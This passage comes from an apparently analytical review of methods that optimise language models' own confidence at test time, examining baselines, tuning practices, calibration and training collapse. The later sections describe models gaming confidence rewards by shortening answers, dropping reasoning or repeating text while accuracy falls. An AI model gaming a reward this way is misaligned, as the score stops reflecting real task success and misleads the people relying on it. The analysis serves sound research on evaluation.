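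Agarwal and colleagues also looked for a task on which confidence is a poor guide, and chose one where the model reads statements about a person's values and predicts whether that person would agree with a new statement. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after being trained to lower its entropy. They ran this test only with the methods that update weights, not with EM-INF, which might well fail to help too because it relies on the same premise.

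The natural control for ∇-Reasoner is best-of-8 sampling, which uses the same reward model but no gradients. On MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5 base model, greedy decoding scored 43.8%, best-of-8 scored 70.2% and ∇-Reasoner scored 71.0%, so best-of-8 achieved nearly all of the 27-point gain without gradients. The gradients seem to matter more for the instruction-tuned models, where ∇-Reasoner beat best-of-8 by 2.6 points with Qwen and 3.6 with Llama.

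On AIME 2025, a plain vote among eight answers, which uses no reward model, scored 22.5% with the instruction-tuned Qwen model, compared with 20.0% for ∇-Reasoner. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that ∇-Reasoner leads on every benchmark for the instruction-tuned models. With the base model, the vote scored 20.0% and ∇-Reasoner 15.0%. Using a larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, raised ∇-Reasoner's scores by less than half a point on both benchmarks where they tried it. Because ∇-Reasoner relies on a separate reward model, these results are evidence about gradients as a search tool and provide little evidence about confidence as an objective.

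Li and colleagues compared LatentSeek with best-of-N sampling, giving each method a similar number of attempts. The table averages their results over five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A "boxed" answer is written inside a standard mathematical formatting command, and JSON is a structured data format.

| Benchmark and answer format | Ordinary prompting | Best-of-N | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
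| GSM8K, boxed | 73.43 | 80.47 | 83.29 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 61.56 | 61.95 | 77.18 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 60.76 | 61.24 | 64.64 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 45.80 | 47.08 | 50.96 |
| AIME 2024, boxed | 4.00 | 5.33 | 10.00 |
| AIME 2024, JSON | 0.67 | 5.33 | 7.33 |

LatentSeek has the highest average in every row. It leads best-of-N by 2 to 5 points, except on GSM8K with JSON answers, where it leads by 15. The gains also depend heavily on the model's initial score. On GSM8K with boxed answers, LatentSeek raised Llama-3.1-8B from 50.19% to 78.54%, but Qwen2.5-14B only from 92.03% to 92.49%.

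GradCuit's strongest competitor was a majority vote among five answers. Yu and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks in two answer formats. Across these 30 combinations, GradCuit averaged 64.5%, the vote 62.1% and ordinary prompting 57.9%. The vote could probably have done better, because they sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and counted two answers as the same only if their text matched exactly. Answers of "1/2" and "0.5" would therefore have split the vote.

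### LTPO without the optimisation

Ye and colleagues compared LTPO with an unusually clean control, which used the same prompt and placeholder tokens but didn't optimise the tokens' vectors. The prompt describes the tokens as compressed reasoning that "might be useful", although in the control they contain no reasoning. On ASDiv-Aug, a set of 1,038 elementary-school word problems, the control raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.58% to 89.50%. Optimising the vectors added another 0.19 percentage points. Almost all of the gain on this benchmark therefore came from the new prompt and the unoptimised tokens.

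The next table compares the control with LTPO on the same model, both with one fixed setting for all benchmarks and with separate tuning for each. The numbers of correct answers in brackets are calculated from the percentages.

| Benchmark | Unoptimised placeholders | LTPO, fixed setting | LTPO, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.67% (1,064) | 80.29% (1,059) | 81.27% (1,072) |
| MATH-500 | 46.20% (231) | 45.80% (229) | 49.00% (245) |
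| ASDiv-Aug | 89.50% (929) | 88.05% (914) | 89.69% (931) |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00% (3) | 13.33% (4) | 16.67% (5) |
| AIME 2025 | 3.33% (1) | 6.67% (2) | 6.67% (2) |
| Average of the five percentages | 45.94% | 46.83% | 48.66% |
| Total correct, of 2,917 | 2,228 | 2,208 | 2,255 |

With the fixed setting, LTPO does worse than the unoptimised placeholders on the three large benchmarks and gets one more problem right on each of the two AIME sets. Its average is still higher because all five benchmarks have equal weight, so one AIME problem counts as much as 44 GSM8K problems. Over all 2,917 problems, LTPO with the fixed setting gets 20 fewer right than the unoptimised placeholders.

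With a fixed setting, the method kept most of the tuned version's gain over ordinary prompting. Ye and colleagues present this result as evidence that the method is robust, but the table reporting it leaves out the placeholder control. When that control is included, the gain that remains with a fixed setting seems to come from the prompt and the extra tokens.

Tuned LTPO does better, beating the placeholders on all five benchmarks with all four models. Much of the average margin again comes from a few AIME problems. Three of them account for 2.00 of the 2.72 points for Llama-3.1-8B, and five account for 3.33 of the 3.82 points for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The best evidence from larger benchmarks is for Qwen2.5-7B, which gets 26 more answers right than with the placeholders on GSM8K and 14 more on MATH-500. Its GSM8K score with tuned LTPO is still slightly below its score with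 ordinary prompting, at 88.17% compared with 88.55%.

A separate experiment on ASDiv-Aug varied k, the number of tokens in the confidence score, from 5 to 100. Accuracy moved by less than a point for each of three models, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the exact form of the reward. But accuracy would be just as steady if the reward had little effect. Of the 18 runs, 13 scored below the unoptimised placeholders, including all 12 with the Llama models.

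Outside mathematics, LTPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 64.40% to 76.40% on Date Understanding, a set of questions about calendar dates, and from 72.63% to 73.09% on StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. These gains are measured against ordinary prompting, so the 12-point gain on Date Understanding could have the same cause as the gain on ASDiv-Aug.

### How LTPO's settings were chosen

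If tuned LTPO beats the placeholders and untuned LTPO doesn't, how it was tuned matters a great deal. For GSM8K and ASDiv-Aug, Ye and colleagues held back 200 training problems and searched over a grid of settings, which is sound practice. With tuned LTPO, Llama-3.1-8B solved eight more problems than with the placeholders on GSM8K and two more on ASDiv-Aug.

MATH-500 and the AIME sets had no training problems to hold out for tuning. The GSM8K training set provided the starting point for their settings, "followed by minimal adjustments". The paper doesn't specify which problems guided the adjustments, and some of them were large. For Qwen2.5-7B, the learning rate is 0.01 on GSM8K, 0.05 on AIME 2024 and 0.0001 on AIME 2025. The two AIME sets are consecutive editions of the same competition, so it is hard to see how tuning on GSM8K could lead to learning rates for them that differ by a factor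 of 500. The most likely explanation is that scores on the test problems had some influence on the choice, though this is an inference from the settings.

Choosing settings by their test scores can produce an apparent gain even when the settings have no effect, especially on a small test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 30 problems, whatever the settings. A single run solves three problems on average, while the best of five independent runs solves about five. On AIME 2024, the placeholders also solved three problems and tuned LTPO solved five. Real problems differ in difficulty, so repeated runs on the same 30 would vary less than in this example, and the number of settings that Ye and colleagues tried is unknown. Still, a two-problem lead on AIME is weak evidence of a real improvement if the settings were chosen partly by their scores on the same problems.

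The unoptimised placeholders had fewer chances of this kind, because they have no learning rate, noise level or number of steps to adjust. Tuning LTPO on one year's AIME and testing it on another's, over several random seeds, would make the comparison fair.

### The 64,000-token test

Most of the LTPO experiments cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which is too short for models that reason at length. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the AIME tests on Qwen3-14B with a limit of 64,000 tokens. With ordinary prompting, the longer limit raised the average score over the two years of AIME problems from 10% to 75%, and LTPO raised it to 80%.

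The last five percentage points come from three more correct answers out of 60, one on AIME 2024 (25 instead of 24) and two on AIME 2025 (23 instead of 21). Even if LTPO corrected three answers and spoiled none, a method with no real effect that changed three results would change them all in the same direction, for better or worse, a quarter of the time. The experiment has no placeholder control, so the prompt could also explain the difference.

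Given the jump from 10% to 75%, many AIME answers at the 4,096-token limit must have failed because the model ran out of space. LTPO's answers on AIME 2024 were about half as long as those from ordinary prompting, so some of its lead at that limit may come from finishing in time.

### What GradCuit's ablation separates

An ablation removes one part of a method at a time to find out what each contributes. Yu and colleagues ran their ablation on five models and three benchmarks with boxed answers, for a total of 15 settings. The benchmarks are GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. The last is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

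| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompting | 60.5% |
| With the inserted sentence, never updated | 62.0% |
| With updates in random directions | 64.2% |
| With updates along the reward gradient | 66.6% |

The inserted sentence, a standard instruction to think step by step, adds 1.5 points. Random updates add another 2.1, and replacing them with gradient updates adds 2.4 more. So about 60% of the total gain doesn't depend on the gradient. With random updates, GradCuit also matches LatentSeek, which uses a reward and averages 64.1% on the same 15 settings.

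In the "random" version, only the direction of the updates is random. It still uses the model's assessment of its own answer to decide when to stop, which amounts to sampling answers until one passes. The version with the fixed sentence has no such filter because it always produces the same answer. The 2.1 points therefore combine the effect of moving the vectors with the effect of filtering answers by the model's own assessment.

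The sizes of the updates suggest that the checking does most of it. The random step has a total length of 0.001. GradCuit's optimiser, Adam, instead moves nearly every entry by about 0.001 in its first step. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model the sentence takes up roughly 13 vectors of 3,072 numbers, or 40,000 entries, so the total length of that step is about

0.001 × √40,000 = 0.2

The gradient version's first step is therefore about 200 times as long as the random one. The random step changes each entry by about 0.000005, which the 16-bit number format would often round away. Changes this small can still determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and so alter the rest of the answer. But the program can hardly search the vector space with them. More likely, it gets a few different answers and uses the model's verdict to filter them.

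This also complicates the last step of the ablation. Gradient updates beat random ones in 14 of the 15 settings and tied in the other, which is too consistent to be luck. But the gradient updates differ from the random ones in both direction and step length, and longer steps should produce more varied answers to choose from. Random steps of the same length as Adam's would separate the effects of direction and length, and so would following the gradient backwards.

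LatentSeek's gains depend heavily on the quality of its reward. When Li and colleagues replaced the model's self-reward with a perfect checker that knew the right answers, the average gain over ordinary prompting was 19.12 points, compared with about 8 for the self-reward in their main results. The search often reaches a right answer that the model fails to recognise. A perfect checker would help any method that makes several attempts, so the 19 points do not measure what the vectors contribute, but they do suggest that the self-reward is the weak part.

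### Sensitivity to prompts, formats and learning rates

The required answer format can affect a model's score more than any of these methods. With ordinary prompting, Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.0% on MATH-500 when Yu and colleagues asked for a boxed answer and 43.4% when they asked for JSON. The mathematics was the same, so the model must have lost many of those 30 points by presenting its answers badly. In JSON, GradCuit scored 68.6% and LatentSeek only 45.2%. A vote among five answers, which involves no optimisation, scored 68.4%. Both GradCuit and voting reject unreadable answers, but voting discards them while GradCuit tries again.

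LatentSeek's results vary even more from paper to paper. Three papers tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with boxed answers.

| Experiment by | Ordinary prompting | LatentSeek | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50.19 | 78.54 | +28.35 |
| Ye and colleagues | 76.88 | 53.15 | −23.73 |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.7 | 82.6 | +0.9 |

Depending on which of these figures is used, LatentSeek greatly raises the score, greatly lowers it or barely changes it. Ye and colleagues used the official code, and their score rose from 53.15% with the boxed prompt to 83.70% with the JSON prompt, which matches what Li and colleagues report for JSON. In another table, Ye and colleagues give the boxed score as 49.89%. One possible explanation for the low boxed scores is that Li and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting "for some models on specific tasks". If the rerun lacked this reward,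 its boxed score would have stayed close to the 50.19% that Li and colleagues got without optimisation, as it did.

An accuracy figure for one of these methods means little unless the prompt is reported with it. If a method beats the baseline only under a prompt where the baseline fails on format, it still helps someone using that prompt, but the gain isn't evidence that the method improves reasoning.

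GradCuit seems less sensitive to its learning rate than LatentSeek. Yu and colleagues multiplied each method's usual rate by seven factors from 0.4 to 1.6 and tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500. GradCuit scored between 51.4% and 53.8%, and LatentSeek between 47.6% and 51.8%. GradCuit's lead looks reliable, but the difference in spread (standard deviations of 0.82 and 1.53 points) is less certain because it comes from one run per rate and the rates span only a factor of four.

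### Running time and the models tested

LTPO itself adds very little time. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 5.69 seconds per problem, compared with 5.81 for ordinary prompting and between 49 and 62 for LatentSeek. Across GSM8K and the two AIME sets, the average times were about 21 seconds for LTPO, 41 for ordinary prompting and more than 500 for LatentSeek. LTPO's prompt asks for short answers, so the unoptimised placeholders might be just as fast, but Ye and colleagues don't report a time for them.

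On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, EM-INF is more accurate than majority voting and takes about a third of the time. For the other methods, the comparison depends on how computation is measured. ∇-Reasoner calls the model up to 40% fewer times than best-of-8 or voting, but does many times more arithmetic. GradCuit generates an average of 2.4 answers per problem, compared with five for voting, but the model must also judge each answer. Yu and colleagues leave this judging out of their count of rounds, although they allow up to 8,192 tokens for each judgement and most of their models get only 2,048 for the answer itself.

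Nearly all of these results come from small open models of 2024 and 2025, mostly in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The largest model, used in the SciCode test, has 32 billion. One practical reason for using open models is that the methods need a model's full logits, hidden states or gradients, which commercial services usually don't provide.

Results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the newest model in the GradCuit study, suggest that the study's findings may not carry over to stronger models. On GPQA-Diamond with boxed answers, GradCuit raised the model's score from 40.9% to 52.5%, but asking the model to reconsider an answer it had judged wrong raised the score to 58.6%. The same request had lowered the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 17.7% to 12.6%. A model that can improve its answers when asked to try again may need adjusted vectors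 less. On MATH-500, though, GradCuit was still the best method for the newer model, at 91.8%.

### What a change in accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is a net figure. If a method fixes some answers and breaks others, the table shows only the difference. Tuned LTPO got eight more GSM8K problems right than the unoptimised placeholders did with Llama-3.1-8B. It might have fixed eight answers and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 52. If the method had no real effect, the difference would typically be about

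√(answers fixed + answers broken)

That is 2.8 problems in the first case, so a lead of eight would be convincing. In the second it is 10.6, so a lead of eight could easily be due to chance, and 52 people would get a wrong answer instead of a right one. The accuracy tables don't include these counts, although the researchers could work them out from the answers they already have.

The tables also contain little information about consistency between runs. Wang and colleagues average four runs on the smaller benchmarks and use one for MATH-500. Yu and colleagues report one run per setting, and Ye and colleagues use one random seed, so these results don't show how many answers would change with a different seed.

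Accuracy scores count hesitant and confident wrong answers equally, so a method can worsen calibration without changing its benchmark results. With Llama-3.1-8B, tuned LTPO got 662 of the 2,917 problems wrong, each time using the vectors with the highest confidence score from up to 20 attempts.

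## What happens to single problems as confidence is raised

Ye and colleagues describe one of LTPO's failures on a MATH-500 problem, which is to find the least positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The answer is 2220, because a multiple of 30 must end in 0 and its digits must add up to a multiple of 3, which takes at least three 2s. The vectors that led to a correct solution had a reward of 4.781. LTPO instead selected vectors with a reward of 6.375, which led the model to answer 120, a number that contains a 1.

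### How the model reached 120

The two solutions start with the same two steps, word for word. In both, the model writes that a multiple of 30 must be divisible by 2 and 3, and leaves out 5. It then arrives at 222, whose digits add up to 6. From there the wrong solution continues as follows:

1. The model doubles 222 to get 444 and writes that this makes it divisible by 10, which is false.
2. It rejects 444 for not being a multiple of 3, although 444 is 3 × 148.
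3. It moves on to 666 and calls it a multiple of 10, which is also false.
4. It starts again by looking for the smallest n for which 30n has only the digits 0 and 2. It picks n = 4 and writes that 120 qualifies.

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the 444 step and call the reasoning behind 2220 sound. But both solutions in the example contain errors. In the one that reaches the correct answer, the model writes that 2220 is the smallest multiple of 222 that is also a multiple of 10, when the smallest is 1110. This error doesn't change the answer because 1110 breaks the digit rule.

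They also describe the wrong solution as fluent and assertive, but its fluency can't have raised the reward directly, because LTPO computes the reward before the model writes anything. The only part of the answer it covers is the first token, which is the same in both solutions. The gap between the rewards may also reflect a fairly small difference in certainty. If k = 10 and the other nine tokens share the remaining probability equally, a reward of 4.781 fits a leading token with a probability of about 0.955, and 6.375 fits one with about 0.992.

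The example shows that LTPO's reward can rank a wrong answer above a right one for the same question, but not how often this happens, because Ye and colleagues chose it to illustrate a failure. They don't name the model. They also don't give its answer when the placeholders aren't optimised, so we can't tell whether LTPO changed a correct 2220 to 120 or failed to correct an answer that was already 120.

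Researchers could measure the frequency by having the model answer from every set of vectors that LTPO tries on a problem, then counting how often vectors that lead to a right answer outscore vectors that lead to a wrong one. At 50%, the reward would be no help in choosing between them. In Mallappa's similar comparison of ordinary reasoning chains, the figure was 58.5% on competition problems.

A related method shows how the choice of score can add a further problem. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Latents Know More Than They Say*, adjust vectors in frozen models that read images as well as text. Their program first uses a few gradient steps to pull the adjustable vectors towards the relevant parts of the image. It then applies the same noise-based update as LTPO to a different score:

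R = average of max(0, Eₖ − Eₖ₊₁) over neighbouring vectors

Here Eₖ is an entropy computed from the most likely tokens at the k-th vector, so the score is higher when predictions become sharper from one vector to the next. But the score ignores every rise in entropy, which makes it an odd measure of growing confidence. Four vectors with entropies of 2, 0, 2 and 0 score 1.33, while four whose entropy falls steadily from 2 to 0 score only 0.67.

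### More steps and smaller gains

If confidence and correctness diverge as optimisation continues, accuracy should eventually stall or fall while confidence keeps rising. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on ASDiv-Aug over runs of 5 to 40 steps with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that the vectors with the best reward were consistently more accurate than those from the last step, and that extra steps brought diminishing returns, which they suggest is a sign that confidence and correctness diverge.

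These differences are all small. The scores range from roughly 87% to 89%, a spread of about 20 problems out of 1,038, and the same model scored 89.50% with unoptimised placeholders.

A noisy search would also produce diminishing returns, even if higher confidence always meant higher accuracy. If the rewards of random draws follow a normal distribution, the best of 5 draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 10 is 1.54 above, the best of 20 is 1.87, and the best of 40 is 2.16. Each extra draw between 5 and 10 adds about 0.08 standard deviations, and each one between 20 and 40 adds about 0.015. LTPO also reduces its noise as it runs, so later draws differ less from one another and are even less likely to beat the best reward so far.

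Noise could also explain the weaker results from the last step. With the published settings for this benchmark and a reward of about 5, LTPO's updates have displaced a typical vector entry by about 0.08 after 20 steps and 0.70 after 40, mostly in random directions. The last vectors of a long run may therefore perform worse because they have drifted, regardless of their confidence.

Ye and colleagues don't report the average reward at each number of steps, which would help separate these explanations. If the reward levelled off together with accuracy, the search had probably stopped finding better vectors. A reward that kept climbing while accuracy stalled would be evidence that further gains in reward weren't improving accuracy. A control that keeps the vectors from a randomly chosen step would also show whether selecting by reward helps.

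*Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* provides somewhat better evidence of over-optimisation. Its program selects among sampled reasoning steps and adjusts no vectors. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 16 candidates for each step, and the program kept the one with the highest self-certainty. Accuracy was highest when the program did this only for the first few steps, and lower when it continued to the end. If the search had merely run out of improvements, accuracy would have levelled off rather than fallen. But this result comes from one model, and each problem was worth a percentage point, so a handful of problems could account for much of the decline.

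The same paper offers a possible explanation for the decline. In solutions that ended up correct, the candidates soon differed little in self-certainty, so choosing among them gained little, while incorrect solutions continued to offer larger gains. Late selection therefore has the most effect on solutions that are already going wrong, where the most self-certain candidate may just state the same mistake more firmly.

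### Twenty-five problems, trained one at a time

He and colleagues drew 25 problems at random from MATH-500, which makes them more representative than a hand-picked failure. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem for 100 epochs. In each epoch the model wrote eight solutions, and each solution's reward was its average log-probability per token, regardless of whether its answer was correct. They tracked whether the greedy answer was correct and whether the highest-reward solution of the eight was.

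The greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. The table shows the four patterns and gives the problems' MATH-500 numbers.

| Greedy answer | Example problems | Highest-reward solution during training |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and increasingly certain | 146, 258, 262 | Right throughout |
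| Wrong, and increasingly certain | 222, 422 | Almost always wrong |
| Changes from wrong to right | 76, 131 | Usually right |
| Changes from right to wrong | 420 | Alternates between right and wrong |

Training changed the model's answer on three of the 25 problems. Two of the changes were improvements, for a net gain of one correct answer. The model also became more certain on these three problems. With so small a sample, the true rate of changed answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

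Training for confidence can change an answer without any new information, even when the change looks like a correction. Suppose a solution can begin with step A, with probability 0.55, or step B, with probability 0.45. The most likely continuation has probability 0.40 after A and 0.95 after B. Greedy decoding takes A, but the average log-probability is −0.76 for the A solution and −0.42 for the B solution, so B earns the higher reward. Training moves probability towards B until B overtakes A and the greedy answer changes. The model already gave the whole B solution a higher probability, but greedy decoding missed it by choosing one step at a time. If A leads to the right answer and B to a wrong one, the same training replaces the right answer with the wrong one.

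The strengthening on the other 22 problems resembles what the sharpening theorem predicts for majority voting. However, He and colleagues changed the model's weights, using 800 sampled solutions per problem, so their rate of 3 in 25 can't be used to predict the rate for frozen models. EM-INF with plain gradient steps can't change a greedy answer, so its rate would be zero. LTPO's rate could be much higher, because a single draw of noise can change the answer.

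The finding about the highest-reward candidate is more likely to carry over to LTPO. In the training experiment, the outcome depended mainly on whether that candidate was right. The outcome in LTPO depends on it even more directly, because the model writes its final answer from the highest-scoring vectors. In the example with 120, those vectors led to the wrong answer.

### Calibration before and after optimisation

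No published study seems to measure calibration or discrimination before and after optimising the logits or latent vectors of a frozen language model. The closest measurements come from image classification. In *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) evaluated test-time prompt tuning (TPT) on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to short text descriptions.

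TPT leaves CLIP's weights frozen and adjusts the vectors of the text prompt separately for each image. It makes altered copies of the image, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and lowers the entropy of their average prediction. The table shows results averaged over ten datasets. The last two methods listed are attempts to fix the calibration.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
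|---|---|---|
| CLIP without tuning | 63.41% | 4.67% |
| TPT, which lowers entropy | 64.62% | 11.67% |
| TPT with an added penalty from *C-TPT* (2024) | 64.48% | 5.32% |
| Choi and colleagues' replacement for the entropy objective | 65.71% | 3.65% |

TPT raised accuracy by 1.2 points but made the calibration error two and a half times as large. The error rose on nine of the ten datasets. On the aircraft dataset, accuracy fell from 23.9% to 23.4% while the calibration error rose from 5.1% to 16.8%. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 40%. *C-TPT* had already reported that TPT increases calibration error, and *D-TPT* (2025) also found better accuracy and worse calibration across eleven datasets.

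The last row of the table suggests that the entropy objective is responsible, rather than tuning vectors for single images. Choi and colleagues still tune the prompt for each image, but they pull the prediction for the original image towards the average prediction for its altered copies. Before averaging, they sharpen the confident predictions and soften the uncertain ones. When the predictions for the copies differ, the average stays spread out, so the final prediction can stay uncertain too.

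These results may not transfer directly to language models. CLIP makes one prediction per image, and TPT sharpens predictions for the same classes the model chooses between. LTPO raises confidence at the placeholders, which might leave confidence in the final answer unchanged. EM-INF is closer to TPT because it sharpens the probabilities from which the program samples the answer.

EM-INF could improve accuracy while harming calibration. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible one-token answers, gives the leading answer a probability of 0.6, and is perfectly calibrated. Sampling picks the leading answer 60% of the time, so the model is right on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of questions. The average probability of the sampled answers is also 52%. If EM-INF sharpens the split to 98/2, accuracy rises to almost 60%, but the average probability of the sampled answers rises to 96%.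 A program could avoid this overconfidence by reporting confidence from the original logits, which are still available. With LTPO, the vectors can change the whole text, so confidence has to be measured again for the new answers.

To fill the gap, researchers could run the same model with and without the optimisation, using the same questions, prompt and placeholders. They would need a confidence measure that the method doesn't optimise directly. For example, they could hold the final vectors fixed, sample 32 answers, and use the share that agree with the model's greedy answer. This gives a number between 0 and 1 for every answer, so they could calculate the expected calibration error without an arbitrary conversion.

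They should also measure discrimination, for example as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Rescaling the confidence using some labelled examples can often fix poor calibration. But if the optimisation pushes both right and wrong answers to a confidence of 0.99, rescaling cannot separate them.

The results would be most informative if they were split into four groups: answers that stayed right, stayed wrong, changed from wrong to right, and changed from right to wrong. A rise in confidence among the answers that stayed wrong would be direct evidence of the problem that Ye and colleagues describe. A third run that keeps the noise and the selection by reward but sets the learning rate to zero would show how much of any change comes from LTPO's updates. GSM8K is large enough for such a test, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama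 model still got 247 of its 1,319 problems wrong with tuned LTPO. A single year's AIME has only 30 problems, which is too few.

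## Evidence from updating weights with the same signals

Researchers have also optimised the same confidence scores by updating a model's weights. They base the training reward on entropy, self-certainty or agreement with a majority vote, and often train for hundreds of steps. These experiments show what happens to accuracy when optimisation continues well beyond the 5 to 20 steps that EM-INF and LTPO take.

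The comparison is weak because training updates weights that every question shares, so the updates accumulate and affect the answers to other problems. The rewards also differ, because training scores the text that the model writes and LTPO scores a row of placeholders. None of the training studies below uses LTPO's top-k formula.

### Large gains from very little training

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, a reinforcement learning method whose only reward is low token entropy. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and training makes the solutions with the lowest average entropy more likely. The paper reports gains on several reasoning benchmarks, mostly after training on the unlabelled test problems.

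In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut the training data to a single problem and took just 10 gradient steps to lower the model's token entropy on its own solutions. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks before and after this training. The averages in the first row are calculated from the separate benchmark scores.

| Starting model | Before | After |
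|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.6% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.1% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.6% | 24.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained by reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 39.1% |

Accuracy peaked at around step 10, then fell as entropy kept falling, which Gao and colleagues call "over confidence". With identical settings, average scores could differ by a factor of two between random seeds. The table reports peak performance, and the researchers preferred a training temperature of 0.5 because its wider spread of results allowed higher peaks, so a typical run would probably do worse.

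The method also depends on labels more than it appears to. The updates use no answers, but Gao and colleagues chose a training problem that the model solves only some of the time, and they needed the answer to check that. Their example problem asks for a wind speed given the pressure on a sail. The listed answer is 12.8 miles per hour, but the relation in the problem gives the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7.

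Some of these gains may reflect better formatting rather than better reasoning. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them about intrinsic confidence rewards. Most had understated the starting models' performance, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the starting model under a standard evaluation.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, used the same Qwen mathematics model as the first row of the table. Training with correct labels raised the model's MATH-500 score by 28.8 points, majority voting by 26.5, incorrect labels by 24.6 and random rewards by 21.4. One-shot entropy minimisation raised it by 25.8. Rewarding incorrect answers helped this model almost as much as minimising entropy, so a gain of that size is not evidence that low entropy guided it towards correct answers. *Spurious Rewards*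 also found that such rewards often failed to help Llama models, and Llama barely improved in the table above.

A later version of the entropy work, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, reports substantial gains with a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers pretrained from scratch on data strictly filtered to exclude the test problems. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation, but formatting could still account for part of the gain. Both versions describe entropy minimisation as reshaping the model's distribution rather than as learning.

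### Rising reward and falling accuracy

He and colleagues ran much longer experiments. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems, with 32 solutions per problem. At first, rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, and the rewards matched the true answers less and less often.

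To check whether poor settings caused the collapse, they varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of solutions per problem and the strength of the KL penalty for five confidence rewards. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable choices only delayed the collapse until around step 1,000, or about four passes through the data.

The sharpening theorem alone doesn't predict this fall. If training only moved the model towards its initial majority answer on each problem, accuracy would approach that of the initial majority vote and stay there. Accuracy can drop below its starting level only if training changes which answers the model prefers.

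*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tests whether wrong majority answers cause the decline. It compares training on true labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones masked out. Ordinary majority-vote training improved the model and then rapidly damaged it, while masking the wrong labels kept performance stable. The majority-vote labels had been growing steadily less accurate before the sharp drop. Masking requires the true answers, so it is useful for diagnosing the problem but is not a practical remedy.

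### How each formula fails

The five rewards that He and colleagues tested did not all fail in the same way.

| Reward | What it computes | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the token probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Negative entropy, averaged over tokens | Text became repetitive |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Log-probability, averaged over tokens | Text became repetitive |
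| Self-certainty | Divergence from a uniform distribution, averaged over tokens | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority voting | 1 if the answer matches the most common one, otherwise 0 | Accuracy declined slowly |

The probability reward favours short answers, just as the summed log-probability does. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token solution gets a reward of 0.37 and a 1,000-token solution gets 0.00004. The longer solution would need an average token probability of about 0.999 to match the shorter one. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out reasoning.

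Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but creates an incentive to repeat, because once a text starts repeating a phrase, the next token is easy to predict. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, and the model adds 200 tokens of repetition with an entropy of 0.02 each. The average falls to 0.26, although the reasoning is no better. He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But that average is the trajectory-level reward in the table, so the model would probably start repeating itself instead.

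Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so shorter or more repetitive text doesn't increase the reward. The slow decline under self-certainty is harder to explain. He and colleagues suggest that comparing each distribution with a uniform one is less aggressive than maximising probability directly. But repetitive text also has sharply peaked distributions, so repetition could still raise the self-certainty score.

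The pattern was different on programming problems. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with four confidence rewards. All four were averages over tokens, yet the answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. Answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens with a reward for passing software tests. Repetition also increased with the confidence rewards. Self-certainty, one of the slowest to fail in mathematics, did worst here, and its accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200. Accuracy with the token entropy reward had peaked at 16.6% at step 30.

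The outcome therefore depends on the model and the task as well as on the incentive a formula creates. A reasoning model's long answers contain passages that express doubt or revisit earlier steps, and dropping those passages could raise average confidence. Jin and colleagues found that words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent. Some of the early improvement may also have come from shorter answers, because answers averaging 7,300 tokens must often have reached the 8,192-token limit.

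They also tested whether confidence could still separate correct programs from incorrect ones. After 105 steps of training on self-certainty, the model was more confident in both, and its confidence scores for the two groups overlapped more than those of a model trained on software tests. Studies of frozen models have yet to measure this loss of discrimination. However, the comparison is with another trained model rather than the original one, and the answers had already become drastically shorter by step 105, so the result doesn't show when confidence became less informative.

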